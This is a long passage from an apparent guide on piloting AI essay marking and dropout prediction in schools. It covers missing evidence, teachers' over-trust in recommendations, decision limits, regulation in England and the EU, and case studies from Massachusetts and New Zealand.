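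Unreadable evidence is dangerous when software treats it as a finding. One of the broken rules that Aaron and colleagues found was meant to warn doctors about low potassium in patients on a certain heart drug. It also fired when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as a note that the blood sample had spoiled. After the hospital group corrected the rule, the warnings fell from 977 a week to 474. A marking system can make the same mistake if it gives no marks to an answer it can't read. The log therefore needs separate entries for blank and unreadable pages.

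Whether evidence was missing or "misread" depends on whether the system had it in usable form. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning about suicidal thoughts that relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. A school's AI system would do something similar if it used a Year 7 note about reading support to describe the same pupil in Year 10. The system misread the evidence if it also had the Year 10 assessment, but if it had only the old note, the newer evidence was missing.

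Evidence that was deliberately excluded should normally stay excluded, even when teachers object. A teacher who knows that a pupil's mother has just died may find a mark of 12 harsh, but the mark is supposed to describe the essay, and the school can take the death into account separately. Leaving a fact out does not make a system fair, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can reveal much of the same information. The analyst therefore still needs some of the excluded facts, kept apart from the system's inputs, to compare results between groups of pupils.

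When evidence doesn't exist yet, it helps to ask whether the decision can wait for it. If it can't, a short reading test in a new pupil's first week may be more useful than any prediction made with no records.

### Asking about accepted recommendations

A teacher who agrees with a recommendation has little reason to wonder what information the system lacked. Slight and colleagues reviewed only warnings that doctors had overridden, as did Alsaidan and colleagues, so neither team could tell how often information was missing when doctors followed the advice. Aaron and colleagues looked only at rules with at least ten comments, and describe their count of faulty rules as a lower bound.

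Suppose teachers in a reveal phase accept 540 recommendations and reject 60. The team checks all 60 rejections and a random sample of 90 accepted cases for missing evidence.

| | Cases | Checked | Evidence missing among those checked | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 60 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 24 |
| Accepted | 540 | 90 | 18 (20%) | 108 |
| All | 600 | 150 | – | 132 (22%) |

The rate among rejections is almost twice the rate in all cases. A team that studied only the rejections would therefore overestimate the overall rate, but would find only 24 of about 132 affected cases. Nobody objected in the other 108 or so. Dividing the 42 affected cases the team found by the 150 cases it checked would give 28%, which is also wrong, because the team checked every rejection but only a sixth of the accepted cases.

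In the same figures, teachers rejected 24 of about 132 recommendations (18%) when evidence was missing and 36 of about 468 (8%) when it was not. They still accepted more than 80% of the recommendations with missing evidence. The 20% estimate for accepted cases comes from a sample of only 90, so it has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the overall rate of missing evidence could be from about 15% to 29%.

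The comparison works only if the team asks the same question about accepted and rejected recommendations. A teacher who rejects a recommendation picks one main code and may choose "criteria misapplied" even when a page was also missing. The form should therefore include a separate question, "Did the system lack anything relevant to this judgement?" For the cases in the check, someone with the full file should answer the same question without knowing whether the teacher accepted the recommendation.

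Teachers should also explain why they accepted the system's recommendation in the sampled cases. The options might be that their own mark already matched, that the recommendation helped them notice something they had missed, that the difference was too small to matter, or that they were unsure and deferred to the system. Cases where a teacher deferred are worth a closer look if the reference judgement shows that the teacher's first mark was better. If the school has time, it can sample a larger share of the cases in which teachers switched to the system's mark, and weight the results to account for this.

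Asking about accepted cases also weakens the incentive to accept recommendations just to save effort. A tired teacher has that incentive when rejecting a recommendation requires choosing from a menu and writing a sentence, while accepting it takes one click. A form that asks for a reason after one in six acceptances, chosen at random, reduces this difference without adding much work.

### Supplying the evidence

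Missing evidence does not always affect the system's recommendation. The simplest way to check whether it did is to supply the evidence and run the same version of the system again.

Suppose the system marked 40 essays that each had a page missing, while the reference panel marked the complete essays. The operator first runs the incomplete essays again to see how much the marks usually vary between runs, and the mark changes by two or more on 4 essays. The operator then adds the missing pages, and the mark changes by two or more on 26, which shows that the pages affect the system's marks.

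The team must also check whether the new marks are better. If 20 of the 26 moved closer to the reference mark and 6 moved away, the repair is worth making. If about half moved each way, the extra page changed the marks without making them more accurate. The system may be giving higher marks to longer work, as the AI models in the British psychology study tended to do. A third run, with a repeated page in place of the missing one, would help to test this.

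When the output does not change, the evidence may be irrelevant, or the system may be unable to use it. The team can find out which by choosing half the cases at random and giving teachers the evidence only for those. If a note about hospital stays improves the teachers' referrals but does not change the system's score, the evidence is relevant and the system is not using it.

The team should not run this test with evidence it excluded for privacy or fairness reasons. It can use fictional files instead, but even a large improvement in accuracy would not settle whether the school should use a pupil's medical history.

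### Testing whether teachers add information

The team can only supply evidence that it knows about. Alur and colleagues offer a test for the rest, which asks whether people's judgements help to predict the outcome among cases that look the same to the system. The idea being tested, the null hypothesis, is that they don't:

Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's judgement and X is the information the system has. The formula means that once X is known, the person's judgement gives no further information about the outcome.

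The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with internal bleeding at three hospitals. The risk score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. They paired patients who were identical on all nine and looked at whether doctors admitted them or sent them home. A bad outcome meant the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

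A pair is informative only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have admitted the right patient in about half of these pairs. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 44 were informative, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, so they evidently used information that the score did not include.

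The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, because they admitted many who turned out not to need admission. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60% and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. A school that compared only accuracy might conclude that the doctors added nothing.

The test does not identify what the doctors knew. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 were informative, which suggests that the doctors' extra knowledge changed the decision for few patients. Alur and colleagues also warn that the test does not account for how the decision might affect the outcome, and that their version works poorly with many inputs.

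A group of schools could use the test on a dropout system with few inputs. They would pair pupils with the same attendance band, test results and suspensions, then check which pupils each tutor had listed as a concern before seeing any scores. Suppose that in 30 pairs, one pupil was on a tutor's list, the other was not, and exactly one of them later dropped out. If the listed pupil dropped out in 24 of the 30, the tutors almost certainly know something that the system's inputs don't capture, because chance alone would produce a result at least that high less than once in a thousand times. A result near 15 would be harder to interpret, because the tutors may know nothing extra, or they may have helped some of the pupils they listed stay in school.

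No two essays are identical, so for marking the team has to match essays by the system's mark instead, which the method also allows. Suppose the system gave 60 essays a mark of 17. The team splits them into the 30 that teachers marked highest and the 30 they marked lowest, and the reference marks average 19 in the first group and 16 in the second. In that case, the teachers can tell apart essays that the system marked the same.

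This result could mean that the teachers had evidence the system lacked, or just that they read the same words more carefully. The team can check by giving other teachers only what the system received, such as a typed transcript without the pupil's diagrams. If these teachers can also separate the stronger essays from the weaker ones, the transcript contained the information and the system failed to use it. Otherwise, the information was probably in what the transcript left out.

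Alur, Raghavan and Shah later used the same idea to decide when to rely on people (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024). They found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but they could identify in advance particular cases where human judgement could improve the predictions. If teachers add information only on essays with diagrams, for instance, the school can have teachers mark those and test the system on the rest.

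### When the system withholds a recommendation

Some systems give no recommendation when their inputs are thin. This is often sensible, but it makes the results easy to misread.

Suppose a system gives a pass-or-fail recommendation on 160 of 200 essays and is right on 144, or 90%. It gives no recommendation on the other 40. The teachers, working alone, are right on 136 of the 160 and 26 of the 40, for a total of 162 of 200, or 81%. The fair comparison is between the system's 90% and the teachers' 85% on the 160 essays that both judged. Using the teachers' 81% would be unfair to them, because it includes the essays they found hardest, which the system skipped. If the school followed the system wherever it gave a recommendation and the teachers everywhere else, it would be right on 144 + 26 = 170 essays, or 85%.

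The report on the pilot therefore has to give four figures.

- The share of cases with a recommendation, here 80%
- The system's accuracy on those cases, 90%
- The teachers' accuracy on the same cases, 85%
- The accuracy of the whole arrangement, with teachers judging the withheld cases, 85%

Unless the share of cases the system answered is reported, a supplier can reach almost any accuracy by letting it answer only the easiest ones. Counting every withheld case as an error is no better, because it penalises the system for leaving a case to a teacher who may judge it well.

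In the silent phase, the team can also ask the supplier to log the output the system would have given on each withheld case. The teachers get 26 of the 40 essays right, so withholding is justified if the system's outputs are right on 22 but excessive if they are right on 36.

Many systems withhold a recommendation when their confidence is low, but Williamson warns that confidence measures do not necessarily reflect accuracy. A rule based on the inputs, such as "no recommendation if a page is missing", is easier to check, because the operator can remove a page from 20 complete essays and count how often the system still gives a mark. Williamson's warning also applies to the low-confidence flags in New Zealand's writing test, covered in a later section, which may not pick out the right scripts.

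The team should also compare groups. A system that predicts dropout might withhold scores for 45% of pupils who joined during the year, because their records are short, and for 10% of other pupils. If the school gives mentors only to pupils with high scores, many new pupils will never be considered, although changing schools may itself be a reason for concern. They need another route to a mentor, such as a conversation with their tutor in the first month.

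In the reveal phase, the analyst reports withheld recommendations separately and leaves them out of the acceptance and rejection rates, because the teacher had nothing to accept or reject. The screen should show which input is missing, since a busy teacher may take a blank space to mean that the system assessed the pupil and found no concerns.

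## Deciding on official use, a longer pilot or a stop

The English department's results at the end of the reveal phase may conflict. Accuracy may have risen while one group of pupils lost marks, or the system may mark well without saving any time. The team therefore has to agree beforehand whether each result will lead to official use, a longer pilot or a stop.

### The decision table

Each numerical measure needs a limit, and the team compares the whole 95% confidence interval with that limit. If the interval lies entirely on the acceptable side, the result supports official use. If it includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the pilot needs more cases. If it lies entirely on the unacceptable side, the result supports a stop.

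The limits below are examples for Year 10 mock essays, where the department plans to show teachers a recommendation after they have marked. They are not an official standard.

| Measure | Official use | Longer pilot | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole process minus accuracy of current practice | Interval entirely above 0 | Interval includes 0 | Interval entirely below 0 |
| Wrong results within two marks of a cut score | No more wrong passes or wrong fails than now | Too few scripts to tell | Clearly more of either than now |
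| Marks lost by any group, compared with pupils who have similar reference marks | Interval entirely below one mark | Interval includes one mark | Interval entirely above one mark |
| Wrong recommendations accepted when the teacher was right, seeded or real | Interval entirely below 30% | Interval includes 30% | Interval entirely above 30% |
| Cases with missing evidence | Below 5%, and the system reports the gap | Above 5%, with a repair to test | Still above 5% after the repair |
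| Staff time per script | Less than now, or the same with better accuracy | Nobody has timed it | More than now, with no better accuracy |
| Appeal route | A rehearsal corrected at least 18 of 20 planted errors | The rehearsal found a fault the school can repair | Nobody can re-mark the work independently |

"Current practice" has to mean what the school actually does, so if a second teacher now checks every script, the new process has to be compared with checking by two teachers. A limit of zero suits a school that wants more accurate marks. A school that mainly wants to save time might accept a process up to one percentage point worse, but it has to choose that limit before it sees the results.

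The 30% limit is a decision about how many pupils may get a wrong result because a teacher accepted the AI's recommendation. In the earlier 1,000-script example, the teacher was right and the AI was wrong on 80 scripts, so accepting 30% of those wrong recommendations would turn 24 correct results into wrong ones. A school that finds 24 too many should set a lower limit.

If the team checks ten groups for a difference at the 95% level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even when there are no real differences. A single surprising gap is therefore a reason to collect more scripts from that group before deciding.

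The department needs a timed rehearsal on old scripts to estimate how much time official use would save. Suppose ordinary marking takes 10 minutes a script, and marking with the system takes 8 minutes plus 90 seconds of scanning. The system would then save 30 seconds a script, or about eight hours per 1,000 scripts. Williamson warns that human review is hard to include without losing the efficiency gain.

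The team rehearses appeals by putting wrong final marks on 20 old scripts and sending them through the procedure. The person who hears the appeal should receive the work without the system's mark or comments. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) notes that students can challenge exam marks, but that explanations for AI-generated marks may be unreliable or unavailable. With a fresh human mark, the appeal doesn't depend on the system's explanation.

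### Failures that a better average cannot offset

Some of these results can be traded against each other. A school might reasonably accept more scanning in return for fewer wrong marks. But four failures should block official use however much average accuracy improves:

- the law does not allow the system to have the planned role,
- a pupil with a wrong result has no working way to get it corrected,
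- the system marks pupils down on an impermissible ground, such as dialect, or
- teachers' review is the main safeguard and teachers accept too many wrong recommendations.

Any change in marking helps some pupils and harms others, so harm to some pupils is not in itself an objection. The first failure is a legal one. The second and fourth leave mistakes uncorrected that the school has promised to catch, and the third harms the same pupils every time. A higher average for the year group does not fix any of these failures.

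### A four-point gain with heavy over-trust

In the 1,000-script example from the reveal phase, teachers who saw the recommendations improved 90 judgements and worsened 50. Accuracy rose from 80% to 84%. Because the same teachers judged the same scripts twice, the uncertainty depends on the scripts whose result changed:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here b is the number of judgements that improved, c the number that worsened, and n the number of scripts. The standard error is √(140 − 1.6) ÷ 1,000, or 1.18 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 4 ± 2.3, or about 1.7 to 6.3 points. Treating the before and after marks as two separate samples would give an unnecessarily wide interval of 0.6 to 7.4 points.

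The formula assumes that the scripts are independent. If 100 teachers marked ten scripts each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the interval would widen to about 1.2 to 6.8. If 25 teachers marked 40 each, it would run from about 0 to 8, and the result would no longer be clear. We assume that the department's result holds up after correcting for this, so it passes the accuracy test.

The pilot fails the over-trust test. Teachers gave up 50 of the 80 judgements on which they had been right and the AI wrong. That is 62.5% (interval about 52% to 72%), far above the 30% limit.

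#### The case for proceeding

Using the system would make 40 more results correct in every 1,000. A pupil who wrongly fails is no better off if the teacher made the mistake without help, and refusing the system would leave those 40 pupils with wrong results to protect teachers' independence.

Human marking is also less consistent than people like to think. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that double marking and moderation exist for this reason, and that AI should be judged on whether it can make assessment more accurate and fair, rather than on whether it is perfect. The argument is sound, although the association promotes technology in assessment and so has an interest in the conclusion. Its evidence is weaker, because it mentions a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of responses and referred less confident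 cases to people, but does not say how often human markers matched the same benchmark.

#### The case against

The gain depends on the system staying as accurate as it was in the pilot. Suppose a new exam question makes it wrong on 64 more scripts per 1,000, all of which teachers had marked correctly. If teachers still accept 62.5% of such errors, they will turn 90 correct results into wrong ones instead of 50, and the gain disappears. If the system is wrong on 100 more scripts instead of 64, accuracy falls to about 78%, below that of the teachers alone. The review is supposed to protect pupils from this kind of change, but it would stop little more than a third of the new errors.

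The total number of mistakes can also fall while one kind becomes more common. Suppose 60 of the 90 improvements corrected wrong passes and 30 corrected wrong fails, while 35 of the 50 new mistakes failed pupils who deserved to pass and the other 15 passed pupils who deserved to fail. There would be 45 fewer wrong passes but five more wrong fails. A school that considers a wrong fail much worse than a wrong pass might prefer its old process.

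A third objection is about legitimacy. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, writes that even a technically perfect marking system does not earn trust if people do not understand how it works or who is responsible for its mistakes. This objection matters a lot for a public exam, but not much for a mock meant mainly to show pupils what to revise.

#### The better decision

The case against is stronger here, mainly because the department could keep the system's marks hidden and send the 200 disagreements to another teacher. That arrangement reached 86% accuracy in the earlier calculation, and it prevents teachers from over-trusting the recommendations because they don't see them. The department should therefore stop the planned arrangement and run a longer pilot of the hidden one. If the department has no time for 200 extra judgements, it should keep its current practice.

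### When to extend the pilot

A longer pilot is worthwhile only if more cases or a specific repair could change the decision. Suppose a department with 180 essays found that 16 judgements improved and 9 worsened. The gain is 3.9 points, almost the same as before, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 9.3. If the true gain is 4 points and teachers change their result as often as in the larger example, the department would need about 680 essays for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above zero, before any correction for markers.

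The team should judge the new scripts separately from the old ones. Combining them and testing again gives a useless system a second chance to pass by luck. The plan should allow only one extension for each question. If the results are still unclear after that, any benefit is too small for the school to detect, and the school can stop without claiming that the system is bad.

### Ofqual's rule on marking

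In England, the decision depends on the AI's role as much as on the pilot's results. In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations to confirm that AI may not be the sole marker (Ofqual, 2024). It cited the requirement for human judgement and the need for precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair.

Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Gateway also applies this rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. City & Guilds tells centres in *Using AI with confidence* that assessors remain fully accountable for marks they give with AI's help.

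Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", in a notice relayed by BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a speech in which Bauckham said AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system, but was not as good at marking as people might think. He also called for legislation and regulation to make clear what AI may and may not do.

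Williamson's working paper for Ofqual states that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, so AI that marks first may not comply even if a person approves the result. The paper leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires. An exam board should therefore not assume that a quick human sign-off is enough, and can ask Ofqual's innovation service for a view before it goes further.

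Ofqual's conditions bind awarding organisations, so they do not cover the department's Year 10 mock. They would matter if the department later used the same system on coursework that counts towards a GCSE.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists certain uses in education as high-risk, including admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Marking that counts towards a result falls under evaluating learning outcomes. The Act does not name dropout prediction, so its status may depend on how a school uses the score. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

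The Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person has to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse an output or stop the system. A school using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no maximum rate of over-trust, but a school would find it hard to describe oversight as effective if its teachers accept 62.5% of the wrong recommendations that contradict their own right answers.

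These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and National Law Review names education as one of those uses. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, probably including many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

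The amended Act also requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee any particular level. In exceptional cases, it allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but only if other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

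#### Whether a shadow pilot counts as testing

The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test on old scripts is therefore probably exempt, but a silent phase on current pupils' work may not be, even though it changes no marks.

The European Union's *Article 60* sets the rules for suppliers running such tests, possibly with a school, outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The main steps, as summarised in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, are to draw up a plan, get approval from the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law requires express permission. The European Union's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) also requires test subjects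 to give informed consent beforehand, so a letter that only lets families opt out would not be enough.

How this applies depends on who is testing what.

| Pilot | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A supplier tests an unreleased marking system on live work in a school | The testing rules are written for this case |
| A school runs its own shadow pilot of a marking product already on sale | The testing rules do not fit, because they concern systems not yet on the market |
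| A school turns a general chatbot into a marking system | The school may count as the supplier, and the testing rules may apply to it |

The 2026 regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not postpone Article 60, so it is unclear whether a supplier has to follow its procedure before December 2027. A school in the EU should ask its national authority before a supplier's unreleased system processes any live work.

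### Staged entry

Official use can begin in a role where the system's mistakes do little damage. Each later stage lets it affect more marks with less independent human judgement, so each needs its own evidence.

The first stage is a quality check on human marks, with large gaps rechecked blind, as in the silent phase. A false flag wastes ten minutes, and a missed error leaves the pupil no worse off than without the check. Ofqual also finds this use the most promising. In the EU it may fall outside the high-risk rules, because the AI Act exempts some systems that only detect departures from earlier human decisions. The Act's preamble gives the example of checking a teacher's grades for anomalies afterwards. A supplier that relies on the exemption still has to document its reasoning before selling the system.

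Even this stage can be unfair. If the system mostly flags generous marks, the senior teacher will lower those and leave marks that are equally too harsh unchanged. Pupils as a whole could then lose marks even if every correction is right. The department should count how many corrections raise marks and how many lower them, then compare these counts with the errors found in a random sample of unflagged scripts.

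At the second stage, the system replaces the second marker. The school should not average the two marks, because if the system tends to give marks too close to the middle of the range, half of that error would carry into the final mark. It is safer to keep the teacher's mark when the two marks are close and have another person mark the script when they are not. Before this stage, the department needs to know how many errors a human second marker catches that the system misses.

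In the third stage, the system marks first and a teacher reviews its marks. Teachers' over-trust in the system matters most at this stage because there is no independent human mark. The evidence has to come from teachers who see the recommendation first, as they would in official use, and the school has to keep planting errors on old scripts for as long as this stage lasts. For regulated qualifications in England, this stage is ruled out unless Ofqual decides otherwise.

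A department can start each stage with one year group for one term while testing the next stage in shadow, with no effect on marks. For dropout predictions, a sensible first stage is to use the score to add pupils to a tutor's list of concerns, but never to remove anyone from it.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

Good results in a pilot do not rule out faults in official use. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a page from the state's education department, describes a mix of human and automated scoring in 2024 for the English essays in the state tests, known as MCAS. In mid-July 2025, staff at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell reported that some scores did not fit their pupils' essays. According to Boston.com, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. She found one score off by one point and another off by two. The third essay had received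 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

The state later said that a temporary technical issue had led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The story also gives an average of one or two affected students in each of 145 districts, which is inconsistent with the total, since 1,400 essays would be almost ten per district. Either figure puts the overall error rate below 0.2%.

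An error that rare would barely change any average in the decision table, and a pilot run before a temporary fault began could not have found it. A random check could easily have missed it too, since a sample of 500 essays would have had about a four-in-ten chance of containing none of the 1,400. For the worst cases, a targeted rule works better, such as having a person read every essay of more than 100 words that receives a zero. Comparing the share of zeros from one day to the next could also reveal a fault that affects a single batch.

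In Lowell, someone who had both the essay and the score caught the problem. Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and a set period each year to report discrepancies, and the school made its report within that period. A school with its own system needs a similar period before marks become final, so that someone can compare each pupil's work with the mark. It can't rely on complaints alone, because many families won't know that a mark looks wrong.

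### Re-testing after a change

The pilot's results may no longer apply after a change of model, prompt or scanner. The department should keep a set of scripts with reference marks, withhold it from the supplier, and run both the old and new versions of the system on it before switching.

Suppose the old version gives the right result on 252 of 300 scripts and the new one on 255. The new version may have corrected 27 results and made 24 others wrong. By the same paired calculation, the change in accuracy could be anything from a fall of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.7. Someone should read the 24 scripts that the new version got wrong and the old one got right, because if 15 of them are by pupils still learning English, the new version has a serious fault that the totals don't show.

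If the new version passes on old scripts, that justifies a short silent phase on current ones, since this year's questions differ from last year's. If it also changes the explanations or the screen, the school needs to test teachers with new seeded errors, because they may trust it more than the old version. If the supplier will not keep the old version running during these tests, the school must either go back to marking by hand or use an untested system on its pupils. The contract should settle this before official use begins.

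### Conditions for withdrawal

The named official needs the power to switch the system off on the same day, without waiting for a committee or for the supplier to agree. The plan should require a pause if

- the supplier changes the version without notice,
- a check confirms that the system has used an impermissible ground,
- one technical fault has affected several pupils' marks,
- the interval for seeded errors accepted lies entirely above the limit, or
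- monthly re-marking finds too many wrong results.

The last of these needs a numerical threshold. If the process was wrong on 16% of scripts in the pilot, a random monthly sample of 50 will contain about eight wrong results. Pausing at 14 or more would cause a false alarm about one month in 45. If the error rate rose to 30%, this threshold would trigger a pause in about two months out of three. Smaller increases would take longer to notice, so the team should also check the total number of errors each term.

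After a pause, the school brings the system back only if it passes the original tests again. If the supplier says it has repaired the fault, the school has reason to start testing. If the school can't test for or repair the fault, the pause becomes permanent.

A school can realistically switch the system off only if its teachers can take over the marking. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reduced human marking, and a department that has let the system mark first for three years may have new staff who have never marked a full set of mocks alone. If every teacher marks some scripts unaided each term, they keep the skill and the school gets new data on how accurately they mark without the system.

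The school also has to deal with marks it has already issued. The log should list every pupil whose result depended on the faulty version, including those who never complained. A person then re-marks their work without seeing the old mark. The school should decide in advance whether re-marking can lower marks as well as raise them. By the time it finds a fault, a pupil may have moved into a higher set because of a mark that was four points too high.

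## New Zealand's writing test, from trial to official marking

New Zealand went from a first trial of AI marking in its writing test to official use in a year. The test is part of a literacy requirement for the NCEA, the country's main school qualification, and students usually take it in Year 10. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) holds it twice a year and grades it Achieved or Not Achieved. A student who misses the standard can try again at the next sitting.

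Each student writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Markers give each piece 0 to 4 marks for each of content, language, structure and accuracy (mainly grammar, spelling and punctuation), so a piece is worth up to 16 marks and a script up to 32.

### The trials of 2024

After people had marked the May 2024 test, NZQA ran a small trial of automated scoring on some of the same responses. In September it ran a pilot on about 35,000 students' scripts. Students received the human marks both times, so both were shadow pilots. NZQA developed success criteria before the pilot's results came in. The education correspondent John Gerritsen reported beforehand that NZQA planned to start official use in May 2025 if the trial succeeded.

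The pilot's results look very different depending on what NZQA compared.

- On the final result, Achieved or Not Achieved, the system and the human markers agreed for about 80% of students.
- On single rubric scores, such as a 3 for content, they matched exactly 62% of the time.
- They came within one point of each other on about 99% of rubric scores, against a target of over 90%.

The first figure matters most to students. For context, NZQA (2025) cited two rates of agreement between people: 87% when supervisors check the marking of end-of-year exams, and 75% when moderators check schools' own assessments. These rates come from other assessments, so they are no substitute for a second blind human mark on some of the pilot scripts.

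In March 2025, NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, estimated that for 50,000 students, having humans re-mark the 5,000 scripts closest to the pass mark would raise agreement with human markers from 80% to 83%. Re-marking 20,000 would raise it to 93%, but about 3,500 students would still get a result that a human marker would have reversed.

The estimate appears to count a re-marked script as agreement, because the person's mark replaces the system's. On that measure, re-marking every script would give 100%, even though the marking would be no better than before AI. The 93% therefore isn't comparable with the 87% agreement between two people. NZQA later claimed that the process gave results "as accurate – or more accurate" than human marking, but it cites none of the reference judgements it would need to show this.

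### Official use in May 2025

In May 2025 the system scored more than 55,000 students' writing. NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who re-marked the writing of 20,128 students, over 36% of the total, without seeing the automated scores. They re-marked pieces within 1.5 points of the pass mark and any that the system had flagged as low-confidence, for example because they were very short or repetitive. If only one of a student's two pieces met these criteria, they re-marked both. Where the human and automated marks differed, the human mark stood.

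This design is careful, since markers can't over-trust a score they never see. But they read only the scripts that the system's scores and flags had selected. If the system scored a poor essay well above the pass mark and didn't flag it, normally no marker would have read it.

In May, the system matched the human markers exactly on 64.9% of rubric scores, which NZQA called an improvement on the pilot's 62%. But the May figure comes from a selection of doubtful scripts, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the system had improved.

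### Two scoring engines

NZQA has used two engines, and accounts of when it used each conflict. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, it created its own model in 2024, trialled it on the September 2025 test and used it to assess students in May 2026. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review that NZQA commissioned, instead describes May 2025 as a pilot of that model.

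Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) state in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* that a commercial engine did the live scoring at both 2025 sittings, while NZQA's in-house engine supported the quality checks. All three work for the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER), which reviewed the in-house model for NZQA. Their account settles most of the question and fits NZQA's own statement that it had hired an outside supplier for May 2025.

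| Sitting | Commercial engine | In-house engine | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Scored the pilot scripts | Also scored pilot scripts, perhaps later | Human marks |
| May 2025 | Live scoring | Scored scripts for comparison | Commercial engine's score, or the human mark if there was one |
| September 2025 | Live scoring | Supported quality checks | As in May 2025 |
| May 2026 | Replaced | Live scoring | In-house engine's score, or the human mark if there was one |

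The official automated scores in September 2025 did not come from the in-house engine. NZQA does not name the engine used in the small trial of May 2024.

The existence of two engines also explains the two very different results for May 2025. NZQA's 64.9% apparently belongs to the commercial engine. Dong and colleagues found that the in-house engine matched human markers exactly on 79.7% of rubric scores at the same sitting. They had merged scores of 0 and 1, which makes matching slightly easier but is unlikely to account for much of the gap.

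The in-house engine may also have had an unfair advantage. ClearPoint reports 38,689 responses from May 2025 in its comparison and the same number in the engine's documented training data. If these are the same essays, the engine may have been tested on essays it had trained on. The developers used cross-validation, which can prevent this by scoring each essay with a version of the engine that did not train on it, but ClearPoint does not make clear whether the comparison used those scores.

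The two reviews also got different results for the same engine and sitting. ClearPoint calculated a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the rubric element, while Dong and colleagues found an average of 0.717 after leaving out blank essays, which a person and a machine will both score as zero. This exclusion and the merged scores probably explain most of the difference. ClearPoint criticised NZQA for having no written rules on how to treat zeros and low-confidence scores.

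### September 2025 and the change of engine

The September 2025 sitting came closest to a silent phase for the in-house engine. The commercial engine set the automated scores, markers worked blind, and reviewers could later compare the human marks with the in-house engine's. The phase was not completely silent, because the in-house engine was used in the quality checks and may have helped decide which scripts people re-marked.

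Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, report that the in-house engine matched human markers exactly on 72.7% of rubric scores and 36.2% of totals out of 16. Its totals were half a mark lower than the human markers' on average. NZQA then retrained the engine before May 2026.

NZQA tested the new engine beside the old one, which is good practice, and had two outside reviews before it switched. But when ClearPoint examined the project in late 2025, NZQA had not defined what results would make the engine ready for official use, and it had no system for detecting a decline in performance.

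ClearPoint also found that NZQA did not receive students' final answers directly. NZQA rebuilt them from snapshots that the exam platform had saved every 30 seconds to five minutes, and nothing in the data definitively identified the final version. Agreement between people and the system can't reveal whether the wrong version was used, because both would have judged the same text.

By August 2026 NZQA had fixed much of this, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026). It had defined acceptance criteria and documented how it cleaned the essays, although staff still had to download and reassemble them. It had also dropped a component that explained individual scores, after deciding it did not need to explain automated marking to each student. The platform could not run a scoring job with an earlier version of the engine, which would make it harder to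 investigate a disputed result or compare versions.

### Which scripts people marked in May 2026

The in-house engine first scored the live test in May 2026. NZQA planned to send about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total, to human markers.

| Group | Approximate size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence or safety flag | 5,500 | To catch off-topic, unusual or worrying responses |
| Scores of 1 or 4 | Up to 1,000 | To check rare scores and provide examples for retraining |
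| Near the cut score | 10,000 | To check the results that a small error could change |

NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* still puts the share at about 40%, close to its plan for 2025.

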